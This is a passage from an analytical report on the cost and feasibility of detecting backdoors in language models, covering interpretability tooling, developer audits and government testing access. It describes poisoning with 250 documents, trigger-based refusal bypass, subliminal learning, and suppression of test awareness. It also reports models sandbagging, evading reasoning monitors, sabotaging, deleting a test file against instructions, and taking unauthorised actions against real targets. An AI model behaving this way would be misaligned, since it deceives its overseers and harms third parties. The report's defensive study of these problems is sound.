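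In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2, a family of small open-weight models from Google. They covered three places in every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models, and a few places in the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting the versions that allow different numbers of active latents. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

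Activations take up far more space than the text that produces them. For the model with 9 billion parameters, 8 billion tokens produced about 100 tebibytes of activations at a single place in the model, or about 14 kilobytes per token. Storing the activations from every place in the two smaller models took about 17 pebibytes, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes.

The team stored the activations instead of running Gemma again each time because it wanted to retrain autoencoders with different settings. It calculated that keeping the data for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as generating it again. A defender who has little disk space or knows the right settings in advance might do better to generate activations as needed.

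The disks also have to be fast. Training one autoencoder on the 9-billion-parameter model at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte a second. Lieberum and colleagues built shared servers so that several training jobs could use the same data without each reading it separately.

An autoencoder with 131,000 latents could process 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older Google design. At that speed, processing 8 billion tokens takes about a day. The 9-billion-parameter model has 42 layers with three places to cover in each, so the same eight chips would need about four months to cover all 126 places once.

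In total, Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Google DeepMind (2024) put the total at about 15% of the training compute for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, not counting some of the work that went into that model's training data. So for a small model, a thorough set of reading tools can take a noticeable fraction of the compute used to train the model.

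### More layers and larger dictionaries

Google DeepMind repeated the exercise for Gemma 3, the next generation of its models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. It needed nearly five times as much storage as the first project.

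The new release also includes tools that read several layers at once. A single idea may be spread across many layers, so separate autoencoders could each find a fragment of it. A cross-layer transcoder addresses this with latents that each read from one layer and contribute to that layer and every later one.

The decoder needs weights for every pair of layers, so its size and the computation needed to train it in the simplest way grow with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues wrote code that skips inactive latents, which made the computation grow roughly linearly instead. The code didn't make the decoder smaller, and they had to split its weights across many chips.

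By a rough calculation, a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million latents for the 42-layer Gemma 2 would have about 390 billion weights, more than 40 times as many as the model it describes. Training it on 3 billion tokens without shortcuts would take about $7\times10^{21}$ operations, or nearly 4,000 hours on one H100 running at half its peak speed.

McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. They trained a second tool, which takes less compute and covers four selected layers, for all five model sizes. The largest model has 62 layers, so a backdoor's mechanism could lie mostly in layers that the second tool doesn't cover, though the single-layer tools do cover them.

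This kind of inspection can be run on models larger than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. AuditBench's white-box tools ran on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and Anthropic has built tools for its own frontier models, whose sizes it doesn't publish. But complete public toolkits are much easier to find for small models than for the largest open-weight ones.

A defender might train an autoencoder with a million latents at each of three places in every layer of a hypothetical frontier model with 120 layers and 16,000 numbers in each activation. If each autoencoder were trained on 16 billion tokens, as the widest ones from Lieberum and colleagues were, training them all would take about $1.1\times10^{24}$ operations, roughly 3% of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Storing all the activations at once would take about 370 petabytes at 32-bit precision, but the defender could work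 through a few layers at a time or store the numbers less precisely.

The figure of one million latents is the least certain number in this calculation. A larger model may represent more ideas, and nobody knows how large a dictionary would have to be to include the idea a defender needs. With 100 million latents, the autoencoders would take nearly three times as much compute as training Llama 3.1 405B.

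Training a larger dictionary, or an autoencoder for every layer, might still not give the defender a latent for the backdoor. An autoencoder learns latents for things that occur in its training text, and ordinary text almost never contains a secret trigger.

### Reading one input

Once built, an autoencoder takes little compute to run at one place in a model. In the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, computing 131,000 latents at one place adds about 5% to the compute needed to process a token. Doing so at all 126 places would take about six times as much compute as running the model itself. A defender who knew which layer to watch could therefore monitor every request with little extra compute.

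Tracing how the latents influence one another takes much more compute. The usual method runs one backward pass through the model for each active latent. If a 100-token prompt had 200 active latents per token, a complete trace would need 20,000 backward passes. An analyst can reduce this number by starting with the latents that matter most to the output and stopping early.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, reverses this balance. It describes an activation in ordinary sentences, so the analyst doesn't have to work out what each latent means. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two copies of the model they want to read. One learns to turn an activation into a description. The other, which keeps only the earlier layers, learns to reconstruct the activation from that description.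 Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

For the largest version of Gemma 3, the reported reinforcement learning run took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. The tool could reconstruct 38% of the variation in the activations before this training and 71% after it. The 576 chip-hours do not include an earlier stage, in which both copies learn from summaries written by another AI model.

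576 chip-hours is a small amount of compute, far less than the cross-layer transcoder above would take. But the tool reads only one layer, and the choice of layer matters. In a model with a planted hidden motive, the output of a tool trained on a layer just before the midpoint mentioned the motive, while tools trained on layers two thirds of the way through picked up only some of the odd behaviour it caused. A defender who didn't know which layer to use might have to train several tools.

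Most of the compute is used later, when the tool describes activations. It writes about 500 tokens for each one, using a copy of the model as large as the original. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that using the tool on whole transcripts becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. They also rule out using it on every token during reinforcement learning, though they think that sparse autoencoders, or simple classifiers on the activations, might need little enough compute for this.

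Overseers save compute by sampling. To measure how often Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, recognised that it was being tested, they read 50 tokens from each response. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, this method found less evaluation awareness than the model had openly expressed in writing. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and only a small part of that text mentioned a test.

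The same thing could happen with a backdoor. If its activity showed up at 10 tokens in a 5,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of them only about one time in ten. Ordinary triggers would at least appear in the prompt or response the defender was examining, but in static detection the defender has no such input and would have to find one first.

An audit can also fail after the defender has spent all this compute. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor found a planted motive in 12% to 15% of its attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it. If attempts were independent, an auditor with the tool would need an average of about seven or eight to succeed once. The tool's descriptions also sometimes include invented details, so a finding needs to be checked by another method.

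### What each defender could afford

Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, is a useful reference for comparing these costs. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each counted as one H100 in the table. The table's figures are based on an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour and, where only the number of operations is known, an assumed speed of half the chip's peak. They exclude storage, staff and failed experiments.

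| Job | Chip-hours | Cost | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for a natural language autoencoder, largest Gemma 3 | 576 | $1,700 | 6 minutes |
| Cross-layer transcoder with 5 million latents, Gemma 2 9B | 3,900 | $12,000 | 43 minutes |
| All of the first Gemma Scope | 35,000 | $105,000 | 6 hours |
| Autoencoders for the imagined 120-layer model, 1 million latents each | 610,000 | $1.8 million | 5 days |
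| 103 students at 1% of Llama 3.1 405B's training each | 32 million | $95 million | 8 months |
| 922 students at 1% of Llama 3.1 405B's training each | 284 million | $850 million | 6 years |
| 922 trillion-parameter students with 300 trillion examples each | 920 billion | $2.8 trillion | 19,000 years |

Only a model's developer is certain to have enough compute to train it again, since it has already done so once. It could therefore consider the version with 103 students. Nine runs would use up the compute for its next several models, and a company in a commercial race has little reason to give that up for a method without a guarantee. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training compute of their closed 2026 models, so outsiders can't calculate how much compute nine runs of those models would take.

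At least one developer can afford to use interpretability tools on frontier models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their tool may be prohibitively expensive at frontier scale, but Anthropic trained one for Opus 4.6 and used it in the audit before that model's release. It also used the tool on Claude Mythos Preview. It hasn't said how much it spent in either case.

The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the best equipped of the government bodies. The government promised it priority access to the country's public AI computing, which includes Isambard-AI. That access isn't exclusive, and there appears to be no public figure for how many hours the institute gets. With a tenth of Isambard-AI, it would need about seven weeks for the imagined frontier model's autoencoders and 60 years for the nine training runs.

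The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a much smaller documented budget. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million to establish the institute that later became the Center. At $3 per chip-hour, the full $10 million would buy about 3.3 million chip-hours, roughly a ninth of what was used to train Llama 3.1 405B. There appears to be no public figure for the Center's current compute, and it may be able to use machines elsewhere in the government.

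The European Union's AI Office oversees the most capable general-purpose models. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with the safety of these models. That money has to pay for expertise and testing as well as compute. Europe has large public supercomputers, but there appears to be no published allocation of them to the Office.

University researchers can sometimes get time on machines like Isambard-AI, but they have to compete for it. In the US, the National Science Foundation has put $9 million into the National Deep Inference Fabric, which hosts open-weight models and lets researchers study their activations remotely, so laboratories don't have to run the models themselves. That funding doesn't pay for a frontier-scale set of tools.

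Google DeepMind released the Gemma Scope tools partly because cost had kept such work mostly inside companies. A researcher who downloads a finished autoencoder needs compute only to run it, and can retrain it for a modified version of the same model with less compute than training a new one would take. McDougall and colleagues made autoencoders for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models by starting from ones trained on the original models.

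Independent auditors generally don't publish how much compute they have. An ordinary research grant would pay for several jobs in the table, but each requires the model's weights, and the public tools cover only open-weight models. To build a natural language autoencoder for a closed model, an auditor would need copies of that model and permission to train them.

A developer could instead let the auditor use the tools it has already built, which would save the auditor almost all of the one-off compute. But an auditor who suspects the developer would also have to verify that the developer hadn't rigged the tools, and rebuilding them independently would use that compute after all.

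## What developers hold, and whether their data are clean

A developer knows that it has the real weights of its own model, and it needs nobody's permission to read the activations or retrain the model. It also has the training data, the logs and snapshots from throughout training. In principle, it is better equipped than the defender in the Christiano game, who receives a finished function with no history. But a developer might not use its access in ways that would reveal a backdoor, and much of its data comes from people it doesn't control.

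### How Anthropic uses its access

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company tested the model before release. Specialist teams measured the dangerous capabilities of several snapshots of the model, including some without safeguards. Another internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised their report. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy made the final decision on safeguards.

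Developers can use snapshots to look for sandbagging that develops during training. If a model learned partway through to underperform on purpose, its scores on the affected tasks should fall from one snapshot to the next. Anthropic checked about 200 tasks for clear drops and found eight. It could explain six, mostly by refusals or flaws in the tasks. The other two, on tasks related to weapons of mass destruction, remained unexplained, although a brief investigation suggested a harmless cause. The check would miss a model that already sandbagged in the first snapshot tested.

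For its next frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also monitored activations during training. It trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and chose latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. It then sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged those where one of these latents was unusually active. Claude models sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. In one, a latent for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria for scoring it.

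A defender with only the finished model couldn't have done this. But Anthropic chose the concepts in advance, and the transcripts came from ordinary training tasks. If a backdoor's trigger never appeared in those tasks, the monitoring would have had nothing to flag.

The sparse autoencoder also missed something that a natural language autoencoder detected. In one training task, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify any tests. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the activations mentioned grading at about a tenth of the tokens, though the model had written nothing about grading. The sparse autoencoder had no matching latent, and Anthropic suspects its dictionary was too small.

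When Mythos Preview behaved badly, Anthropic's researchers also searched the training data for phrases or commands from the incident, and sometimes found examples that had rewarded similar behaviour. This was more productive than their attempts to trace the effects of training to particular internal mechanisms. However, the search starts from bad behaviour that someone has already seen, and a defender looking for an unknown backdoor has no such example.

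### Suppressing awareness of a test

Developers can also use the weights to make a model behave as though it were not in a test. Anthropic collected pairs of similar prompts, one describing an agent that realises it is in a test and the other describing an agent that doesn't. Subtracting the activations on the second kind from those on the first gave a direction $v_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. During an audit, the researchers replaced each activation $h_\ell$ with

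$$h_\ell' = h_\ell - 0.1\,v_\ell .$$

They scaled the directions so that a multiplier of 1 matched the typical size of an activation in the middle of the model. Multipliers much above 0.1 began to garble the output. They made two more sets of directions in the same way, one for sensitivity to monitoring and one for behaving differently when observed, and used unrelated directions as a control.

On an early version of Mythos Preview, suppressing each of the three made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with people trying to misuse it. Deception increased only slightly, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it. Anthropic reports that awareness of testing had a moderate effect on Opus 4.6, again mainly on cooperation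 with misuse.

Suppression is well suited to deceptive alignment, where the trigger is the absence of signs of a test. A black-box tester has to remove those signs from the prompt one at a time, without knowing which ones the model uses. Suppression can imitate their absence without anyone identifying them, if the suppressed direction captures how the model recognises tests. It would not help reveal a backdoor triggered by a password.

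Anthropic also measured how often Mythos Preview showed awareness of being tested during the final tests. Anthropic generated a description of the activation just before each of the model's turns and looked for references to a test. Of the turns in its automated audits, 83.0% showed no awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed some. In Apollo Research's breakdown, 6.5% of turns showed awareness only in the activations and 0.8% showed it in the text. An auditor who could read all the model's reasoning but not its activations would therefore have missed about eight cases for each one that appeared in the text.

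These rates depend heavily on one tool, which sometimes invents details. A simpler detector agreed with it only weakly. On the other hand, the tool found unspoken awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding work at Anthropic, so it doesn't see tests everywhere. (Coding is also calmer than most audit scenarios, and Anthropic warns that false alarms could be more common when more is at stake.)

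### Later models

Anthropic's later models have continued to show awareness of tests. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's rates of test awareness and of reasoning about grading as significant, and adds that the model doesn't always put either into words. Anthropic reports in another card that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties.

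*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that some conclusions of this sort are too confident. It objects that Anthropic underestimates test awareness and mostly uses evaluator models from the same family as the model under test. The second objection also applies to Opus 4.6, since Anthropic used Opus 4.5 to monitor that model's work inside the company and Sonnet 4.5 to look for sandbagging. If related models share a fault, they may agree because of it, as students with a shared fault would in the voting defence.

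Developers can read a model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI now monitors this text for every internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models. But OpenAI has found that this evidence is getting worse. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to avoid detection, it could sandbag without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the full system card, which describes the drop in monitorability as a "substantial decrease".

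OpenAI points out that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It considers Astra better aligned overall, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if those flags depend on the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning would receive fewer of them. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on their reasoning text, and because it has the weights, it can at least try to develop such methods.

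### Two hundred and fifty documents

Clean data may be harder for a developer to obtain than access to the model. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on public web pages, private data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and data generated inside the company. It removed duplicates and filtered the data, but an attacker could still write web pages or get hired as a contractor, so the defender can't assume that all the data are clean in the theorists' sense.

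The experiment with 250 malicious documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smallest also on half and twice that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

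Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote nonsense after the trigger but normally otherwise. The researchers measured nonsense by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

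The number also determines what share of these documents a filter has to remove. If an attacker puts 1,000 of them on the web, removing 75% leaves 250, which is enough for the attack, while removing 90% leaves 100, which was too few in the experiment.

Nonsense is a convenient behaviour to study because researchers can measure it in a model that has only learned to predict text, but it is a poor stand-in for most backdoors that would worry a defender. A filter for low-quality text might well catch hundreds of random tokens in a row, whereas a plausible program with one security hole would look much more like ordinary data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours, such as an agent acting maliciously only in certain settings, need more poisoned documents.

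The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught an open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data.

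In another experiment, the researchers tested a more harmful behaviour by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. To carry out this attack, someone would need access to the fine-tuning data, perhaps as a contractor.

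Poisoning also undermines an argument for the student vote. The Alignment Research Center expects training to remove misbehaviour that is common in the training data, but training on poisoned documents rewards the misbehaviour. Poison made up about 1.6 in every million training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. The voting guarantee starts to be useful only when that share is below $1/d$, where $d$ is the model's VC dimension. If $d$ is about 13 billion, the share is roughly 21,000 times too high. A developer could therefore not rely on the guarantee if it drew the students' inputs from the same web text, and would need a source where the trigger was much rarer, such as prompts written by trusted staff.

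### A preference hidden in numbers

A student model can also pick up a trait from a teacher's outputs that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the set-up in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student then says "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

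Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student started from the same base model, or from closely matched ones. A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights are the student's plus a small change $u$, and the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Ju$. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, measured by squared error, changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}Ju$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

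$$u\cdot(\eta J^{\top}Ju)=\eta\,\lVert Ju\rVert^2\ge 0 .$$

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the training inputs are about. If the two models started from unrelated weights, $u$ wouldn't be small and the calculation wouldn't apply.

The calculation doesn't show whether the step is large enough to transfer a noticeable trait. Nief and colleagues found that this depends on how the student is trained. In their experiments, the effect appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the size of the addition, called its rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. They mostly used two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and found no effect in Llama 3.1.

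The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The table shows how often Qwen mentioned wolves in its answers after rank-8 training on numbers generated by a teacher model biased toward wolves. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

| System prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
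| "You are Qwen…" | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Empty | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The last row looks very much like a backdoor. The student talks about wolves almost every time under one system prompt and hardly ever under another, although its training data were filtered lists of numbers. A developer who inspected those lists would find nothing wrong.

This is a problem for defences that train new models on a suspect model's outputs. In the Christiano game, the suspect model answers 0 or 1, and a sample that misses the backdoor contains exactly the answers the original function would have given, so a new model trained on that sample can't learn about the backdoor. But a language model's answers carry much more information. A backdoored model might choose slightly different words or numbers from a clean one on nearly every input, so the fraction $\varepsilon$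 of inputs on which they differ might not be small.

The voting defence is safer if each student starts from new random weights, because the students then don't share a starting point with the suspect model. But training 922 students this way takes a lot of compute. To save compute, a developer would be tempted to start from the suspect model's base model and use LoRA, and subliminal learning occurs under those conditions. Training all the weights instead might avoid the problem, but the evidence so far comes from preferences for things like animals, not from backdoors with rare triggers.

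Developers already train models on the outputs of earlier ones. The later training of Opus 4.6 began with reasoning transcripts from previous Claude models, largely Opus 4.5. Anthropic has also tested whether Opus 4.6's reasoning contains hidden information. It trained the model's base version on 11,000 mathematical transcripts from an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.6, using either the original wording or another model's paraphrase. Both approaches led to about the same score on a mathematics competition, so the original wording probably contained no hidden help with mathematics. The experiment wasn't designed to detect a transferred preference or backdoor, which could leave the mathematics scores unchanged.

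### Whether the logs amount to training knowledge

A developer's logs can include every document and every update to the weights, but that doesn't mean anyone could find a backdoor in them.

Poisoned documents are hard to find partly because training datasets are so large. If 250 of them were hidden in Llama 3.1's 15 trillion training tokens, and the other documents had the same average length, a random sample of a million documents would have about a 3% chance of including even one. Searching for a phrase is much faster, as Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview shows, but the searcher has to know the phrase. Full logs are therefore more useful for explaining a backdoor after its discovery than for finding one.

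The logs also record what data arrived, but not always how it was made. For text from the web, a data supplier or a contractor, the log may begin with a finished file. If an attacker wrote that file, the steps that would have exposed the trigger rule happened elsewhere. Kaneko's method for reconstructing such a rule would still need labelled examples of the trigger, and the log wouldn't have those labels.

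If another model wrote some of the training data, a full record would have to include that model's training. Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts by Opus 4.5, so a backdoor in Opus 4.5 could in principle have affected those transcripts. Anthropic should have the records for both, and for the earlier Claude models. It can't supply such a record for contractors' work if the contractors used another company's model without mentioning it.

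Developers also make mistakes. Anthropic tried to avoid rewarding or penalising Opus 4.6 for what it wrote in its reasoning, but a technical error caused this to happen in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, mostly late in training. Anthropic found the error and disclosed it, which is a good sign for its records. Still, if there were ten million episodes, 0.01% would be 1,000.

An insider who can alter the training data may also be able to alter the log. A developer could limit this risk by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of each data file and snapshot as training proceeds, and immediately giving the fingerprints to an outsider. Any later change to a file would then produce a mismatch, but the fingerprints would not reveal entries that were false when they were recorded. The checkpoint encryption that OpenAI introduced for Astra protects against people without the key, but it does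 not show how a checkpoint was produced.

A stronger check is to repeat part of the training. An auditor would take one snapshot, train it on the recorded data with the recorded code and random numbers, and see whether the result matched the next snapshot. Outsiders can do something close to this with Pythia, a family of open models whose makers published the code, the intermediate snapshots and the internal state of the training algorithm. Souly and colleagues used these to resume a model's training halfway through and teach it to switch to German.

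If an insider secretly added 250 poisoned documents at random points in training and left them out of the log, an auditor who repeated 1% of the training would have about a 92% chance of covering at least one of them. If the insider had put them all into one short stretch, the chance would be only about 1%. Even if the auditor repeated the right stretch, one extra document might change the weights too little to distinguish from the rounding errors of large computations. If the poisoned documents were in the log, the repeated training would match the original, and the audit would not detect them.

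The internal reviews in the Opus 4.6 card leave the final decision on safeguards to the chief executive and another company officer. That is reasonable when the threat is a stranger who poisons web pages. But if the suspects include senior executives, as they do for secret loyalties, the company can't settle whether its data are clean by checking its own records. Someone outside the company would have to repeat part of the training, which would require the snapshots, the data and the code.

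## What government institutes are given

There appears to be no public record of a developer giving any government body the snapshots, data and code needed to repeat part of a frontier model's training. The UK and US institutes work by agreement with developers, who mostly give them models to query, often with some safeguards switched off. The European Commission has a legal right to ask for more, but has been able to enforce that right only since August 2026.

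### Early access in the UK

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests closed models that developers have chosen to share. AISI (2026) calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. It signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft in May 2026.

In November 2025 AISI published alignment tests of three Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. Two months earlier, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic had said that government researchers received models at several stages of development, configurations it didn't offer to the public, and internal security information. The researchers also worked with data on its classifiers, the separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

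A tester with several snapshots can look for the sudden drops in score that Anthropic treats as a possible sign of sandbagging. Classifier data are less useful for finding a backdoor because they describe the defences around the model rather than how Anthropic trained it.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to make it generally available, and offered it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Even so, AISI tested the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that this checkpoint could break through both of its simulated computer networks, the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. No earlier model had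 completed the second network.

AISI therefore had at least two versions of a model that the public couldn't use. But the results for each version apply only to that version, so testing a checkpoint could not reveal a backdoor that an insider planted after AISI received it. No public record appears to show AISI inspecting the weights or activations of either version.

AISI knows how to use model weights. Its blue team had access to them in the sandbagging game, and it has published research on white-box methods for controlling AI systems since July 2025. So if it isn't using such methods on closed frontier models, the more likely reason is that developers haven't given it the necessary access.

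Some of AISI's access extends beyond the models. In July 2026 it described how its staff attack the monitors that frontier companies use internally to catch misbehaving AI systems. These attacks could show whether a company would notice a backdoor in action, which is separate from whether the model has one.

### Tests with the classifiers off

In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in a total of 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI, as a trusted testing partner, can disable the classifiers that normally block hacking, and that it did so here to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI gives the same account of the tests on Sol.

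Turning off a classifier doesn't change the model's weights, so AISI was presumably testing the same network that customers use. A developer can also remove safeguards by retraining the model to refuse less, which does change the weights. Retraining might remove a backdoor that the public version has, or introduce one that it lacks. The version with its classifiers off is therefore better for a defender looking for backdoors, though a version retrained to refuse less may reveal more about dangerous capabilities.

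AISI had also given the models access to the live internet. In 10 of the 122 runs, the models took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it stopped the tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models. It has since tightened its security. A developer deciding whether to give an institute a copy of its weights now has to consider accidents like this as well as theft.

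### Reading Astra's reasoning

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. The Next Web reported that month, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, that OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off during the tests. Nothing was connected to the internet, and other language models simulated the tools and websites that Astra used.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises AISI's measurements of how often Astra attacked targets outside the difficult hacking challenge it had to solve. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

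The second result depended on AISI having enough access to run the test many times. If the true rate was 2 in 500, a tester limited to 100 runs would have about a 67% chance of seeing no attacks. How long AISI had the model before release doesn't appear to be public, but it had enough access for about a thousand long runs.

AISI could also read Astra's raw reasoning, which ordinary users can't. Astra often asked the user for permission to act and sometimes went ahead after getting only an automated message. In some of those cases, its reasoning correctly identified the message as automated. A tester who saw only Astra's actions might have concluded that it had mistaken the message for a person's approval.

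Astra frequently considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. Its reasoning did not show whether it attacked only when it had worked out that the targets were fake. If it did, the tests would be much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. AISI says it is running more experiments to find out.

An experimenter could test this directly by editing the speculation out of Astra's reasoning, as was done with o3, or by suppressing the matching activations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI lets AISI do either.

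AISI may learn less from raw reasoning as models gain more control over it. Astra followed OpenAI's instructions on how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, 60.9% of the time in reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also cites AISI tests suggesting that the length of task Astra can do without written reasoning has grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer customers a version with reasoning turned off, so AISI probably got special access to that configuration. The access is useful because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't catch what the model does without writing any.

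### When a developer declines

AISI's access depends on developers continuing to agree to it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic didn't give AISI the model for pre-release testing, although similar US organisations had it. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of this testing.

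In April 2024 the UK and US institutes agreed to share access to models, but AISI evidently didn't get this model before its release. eWeek points out that a later review can still find problems, but it will be too late for AISI's findings to change the safeguards before launch.

This also limits what AISI can do about a dishonest developer. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company that knew its model had a backdoor could, without breaking any rule, refuse to hand over the model.

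### The US Center

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also works through agreements. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date to August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

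By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST doesn't say whether that means switching off classifiers or supplying retrained models, and it doesn't mention raw reasoning, fine-tuning, weights or training information.

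The agreements support testing in classified environments, and experts from other parts of the government can take part. NIST doesn't say whether the model runs on government computers or on the developer's own secure machines. If a copy ran on government computers, the government would physically have the weights, even if the agreement didn't let anyone inspect them.

CAISI's record is harder to judge than AISI's because fewer details of individual tests are public. The figure of forty evaluations doesn't show how deep the access was, since it could refer to forty thorough investigations or many short ones on a few models.

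The two institutes have better access to some foreign models than to American ones. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Anyone can download its weights, so the institutes could read its activations, fine-tune it or run Microsoft's scanner on it without the developer's permission, but they would still know little about how it was trained.

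AISI also has partnerships with other governments. In May 2026 it agreed to work with the Australian AI Safety Institute on testing methods and to share research, and in June it issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany. Its summaries of these partnerships don't mention white-box access to a closed model.

### What European law allows

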